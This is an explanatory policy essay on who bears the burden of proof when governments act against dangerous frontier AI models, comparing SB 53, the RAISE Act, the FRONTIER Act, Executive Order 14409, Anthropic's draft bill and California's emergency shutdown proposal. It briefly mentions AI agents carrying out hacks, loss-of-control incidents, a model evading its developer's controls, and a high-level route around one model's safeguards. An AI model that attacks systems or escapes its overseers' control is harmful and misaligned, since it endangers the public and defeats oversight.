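California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the California State Assembly's summary. The developer also has to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that doesn't comply, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Crossing the law's compute threshold doesn't create a presumption that a model is dangerous.

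Suppose a company runs a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues and can't tell whether its model helps novices in the laboratory. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment but allows it to release the model. The attorney general could sue the company for hiding the result, or for ignoring a commitment in its framework to hold back such a model. The state would have to prove that the company broke the law, not that the model is dangerous. A vague framework would make a breach harder to prove.

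The law's reporting duties also have gaps. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that SB 53 sets a high bar for the incidents that companies must report. On 18 September, Newsom ordered a review of the law and asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hacks by AI agents. Officials may not be able to use an attack as evidence if nobody has to report it.

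New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Even under the ban, developers wouldn't have had to prove safety in advance, because the attorney general would have had to sue and show that the risk was unreasonable.

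Jefferson Public Radio describes Illinois's law, SB 315, as similar to California's. Members of Congress group all three laws together when they propose to replace state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting with federal ones.

A state can also sue after something has gone wrong. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for attacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. As the plaintiff, Bonta has the burden of proof.

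### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if it is the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July, uses the same thresholds, as does Anthropic's draft bill.

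The floors set a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Suppose one model has a 5% chance of causing 2,000 deaths, or 100 expected deaths, and another is certain to cause 40. The first is almost certainly a catastrophic risk, but the second doesn't count as one because 40 deaths is below the floor, even though it is much easier to prove. If a third model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 60 people, officials and judges have to decide whether that risk is material without a numerical threshold.

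The single-incident condition can also exclude large losses. If criminals use a model to steal $4 million from each of 500 small companies, they take $2 billion in total, but no single theft comes near the floor. Prosecutors could argue that the whole campaign was one incident, but a judge might not agree.

The FRONTIER Act also excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". Under this exclusion, a developer can make the marginal-risk argument by pointing to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives them out. The main definition is less clear. It covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and help that a rival sells to any paying customer might count as publicly available.

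### A secret benchmark and a sudden directive

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told several agencies to build a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

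A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order says that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order therefore doesn't require the developer to show that its model is safe, and it gives the government no new power to stop a release by showing that the model is dangerous.

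Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but says that it builds significant machinery for reviewing models before release. That machinery could later support a mandatory rule. Because the threshold is classified, however, outsiders can't tell whether the director has set it sensibly or applied it the same way to every company.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government sent Anthropic a separate letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

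The government relied on its export powers, which the order's promise about licensing didn't limit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only verbally a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also argued that recalling every model with a narrow weakness of this kind "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

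This is Anthropic's account, and the company had reason to make the evidence sound weak. If the account is accurate, the directive put the whole burden of proof on the company without giving it a standard to meet, and Anthropic had to persuade officials to reverse their decision without knowing exactly what had worried them.

The two sides then discussed a shared technical method for evaluating such weaknesses, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports.

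The administration returned to voluntary promises on September 29, when Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The government can't enforce it in court, so the accord creates no legal burden of proof.

### Anthropic's draft: persuade a judge first

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic had a strong interest in limiting the government's power to stop a model. In October, it confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if a disaster above one of the two floors was both foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

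Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found such a risk. The department could then suspend the model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend it at all.

So the government would have to persuade the judge on four points: the kind of danger, whether anyone could foresee it, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. If it had an 80% chance of succeeding on each point, independently of the others, it would win about 41% of its cases (0.8^4). The published accounts don't give the standard of proof, which could make the government's task much easier or harder.

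CNA calls the risk "imminent", while Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls it "near-term". The difference matters most for biology. If a model explains to someone how to make a virus, the attack may be a year away, and a judge might not consider that imminent. By the time the attack is imminent, the person no longer needs the model, so suspending the model would achieve little.

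The draft seems narrower than some of the options in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which the company published in June and says the bill represents. Anthropic (2026) suggested there that an agency might also act if a developer hadn't completed its risk reports, or if an outside evaluator hadn't had enough time or access. The agency could seek to bar the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, without having to prove that any model was dangerous. The developer would therefore have the burden of production.

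Anthropic wanted a court involved to prevent "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". It also wanted the agency to treat equally capable models alike and not to penalize a developer on unrelated grounds. Anthropic had recent cause for concern, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International notes that the floors are high and that a company the bill would regulate helped to write them. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* points out that none of the recent incidents involving AI agents had caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The draft doesn't require past harm, but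 without it the government would have to rely on forecasts.

### The FRONTIER Act: act first, then justify it

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model without going to court first. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding.

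The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary has the burden of justifying the order, so the developer should win if the evidence is evenly balanced. The model stays off while the developer waits for a decision.

Under the bill, developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $5 billion have another duty, which comes closer to proving safety. They must hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess whether they have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model expected to save 1,000 lives through medical research could pass even if it also had a 1% chance of killing 50,000 people, or 500 expected deaths. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, has a limit above which it considers the risk unacceptable.

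A verifier would also bear a burden of proof if a model it had verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards. The government would have to revoke the verifier's license unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not adopting it. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to record their doubts in writing.

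The emergency power wouldn't apply if a verifier concluded that a model's risks outweigh its benefits but no catastrophe was imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that otherwise welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such problems early.

An official in the Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute threshold above 10^26 operations but couldn't lower it. Raising it would reduce false alarms, but not the number of dangerous models that fall below the threshold, which grows as training gets more efficient.

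The bill hadn't become law by December. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a House vote in December.

### California's emergency shutdown

The report Newsom ordered, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. It proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt to a model if there is "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could then challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters adds that the power would apply when a company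 refused to contain its system.

The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction against the order. American courts normally require the party asking for one to show that it is likely to win. So even if the state eventually has to justify its order, the developer would probably have the burden of proof in the first few days, when it most wants the model back online.

Supporters want the state to be able to act within hours, because an escaped agent can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare their arguments. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". An immediate order also removes a company's incentive to prolong the case, since its model stays off until the dispute ends.

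Critics can point to Fable 5, which hundreds of millions of people lost access to for 19 days over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. Even if a court lifts a mistaken order, a hospital or software company can't recover the weeks it lost. Anthropic did not reject California's report, however. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation.

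Under the report's proposals, developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters. Random Lengths News says the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent verification throughout training, development and deployment. The report also suggests that the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. An employee of METR had told the California Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

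None of this is binding unless California's legislature passes a law, and its members were due back on 7 December. Both federal bills would override some state AI rules, but the FRONTIER Act's summary mentions transparency, auditing, verification and incident reporting, not emergency shutdowns. If Congress and California both passed their proposals, a court might have to decide whether the state could use its emergency shutdown power.

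### The cost of waiting

Whether the government should act before or after a court review depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model on causes $200 million of expected harm a day, and switching off a harmless one costs its users $10 million a day (both figures are invented). By the earlier formula, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*), the government should act first if the probability of danger is above about 5%, and otherwise wait for the court.

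If the court takes two weeks, both losses are 14 times as large. A faster court would reduce the loss from either mistake, but it wouldn't change which default is better. That depends on the probability of danger and how bad the harm would be.

Whether California's "compelling evidence" standard fits this reasoning depends on what the evidence must show. Officials might have compelling evidence that a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, because several teams have independently found the same fault. If evidence of that risk is enough, they could act, since 10% is above the cutoff. If the evidence must show that a disaster is highly probable, they couldn't, even though acting would be right on average.

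Fable 5 shows how much it matters whether the government has to prove its case before or after a model goes offline. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would probably have failed to persuade a judge on the evidence Anthropic describes, and the model would have stayed online. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to state the reasons and, if Anthropic asked, defend them at a hearing. But if the hearing was slow, a weak case could have kept the model offline for as long as the actual suspension did, because a provisional order can last 45 days, more than twice that long.

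### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | What follows | Who must show what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Extra duties to test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Above the line, the developer can rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
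| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A signatory has a systemic-risk model | The developer goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable | The developer justifies its own criteria and applies them with a safety margin | The developer first, under the Commission's supervision |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Illinois's similar SB 315 | In California and New York, more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publication and incident reports | The state must show that a company broke the rules, and nobody has to show that the model is safe | The courts |
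| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | A classified level of cyber capability | The developer can give the government early access | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | The NSA's director sets the level, and the developer chooses whether to take part |
| Fable 5 directive (June 2026) | No published threshold | Immediate loss of access | The developer had to change officials' minds, with no stated standard | The federal government |
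| White House accord (voluntary) | A company signs | Internal controls and outside auditors | No enforceable burden | The companies |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 people killed or seriously hurt | Suspension after a court order | The Commerce Department must persuade the judge, by a standard that published accounts don't give | A federal judge in Washington, D.C. |
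| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk, with the same floors | Suspension for up to 45 days, or 90 after a written finding | The Secretary must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing | The Secretary of Commerce, then the courts |
| California's November report (proposal) | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control | Immediate shutdown | The state needs "compelling evidence", but a developer that wants a quick injunction would normally have to show that it is likely to win | State officials, then the courts |
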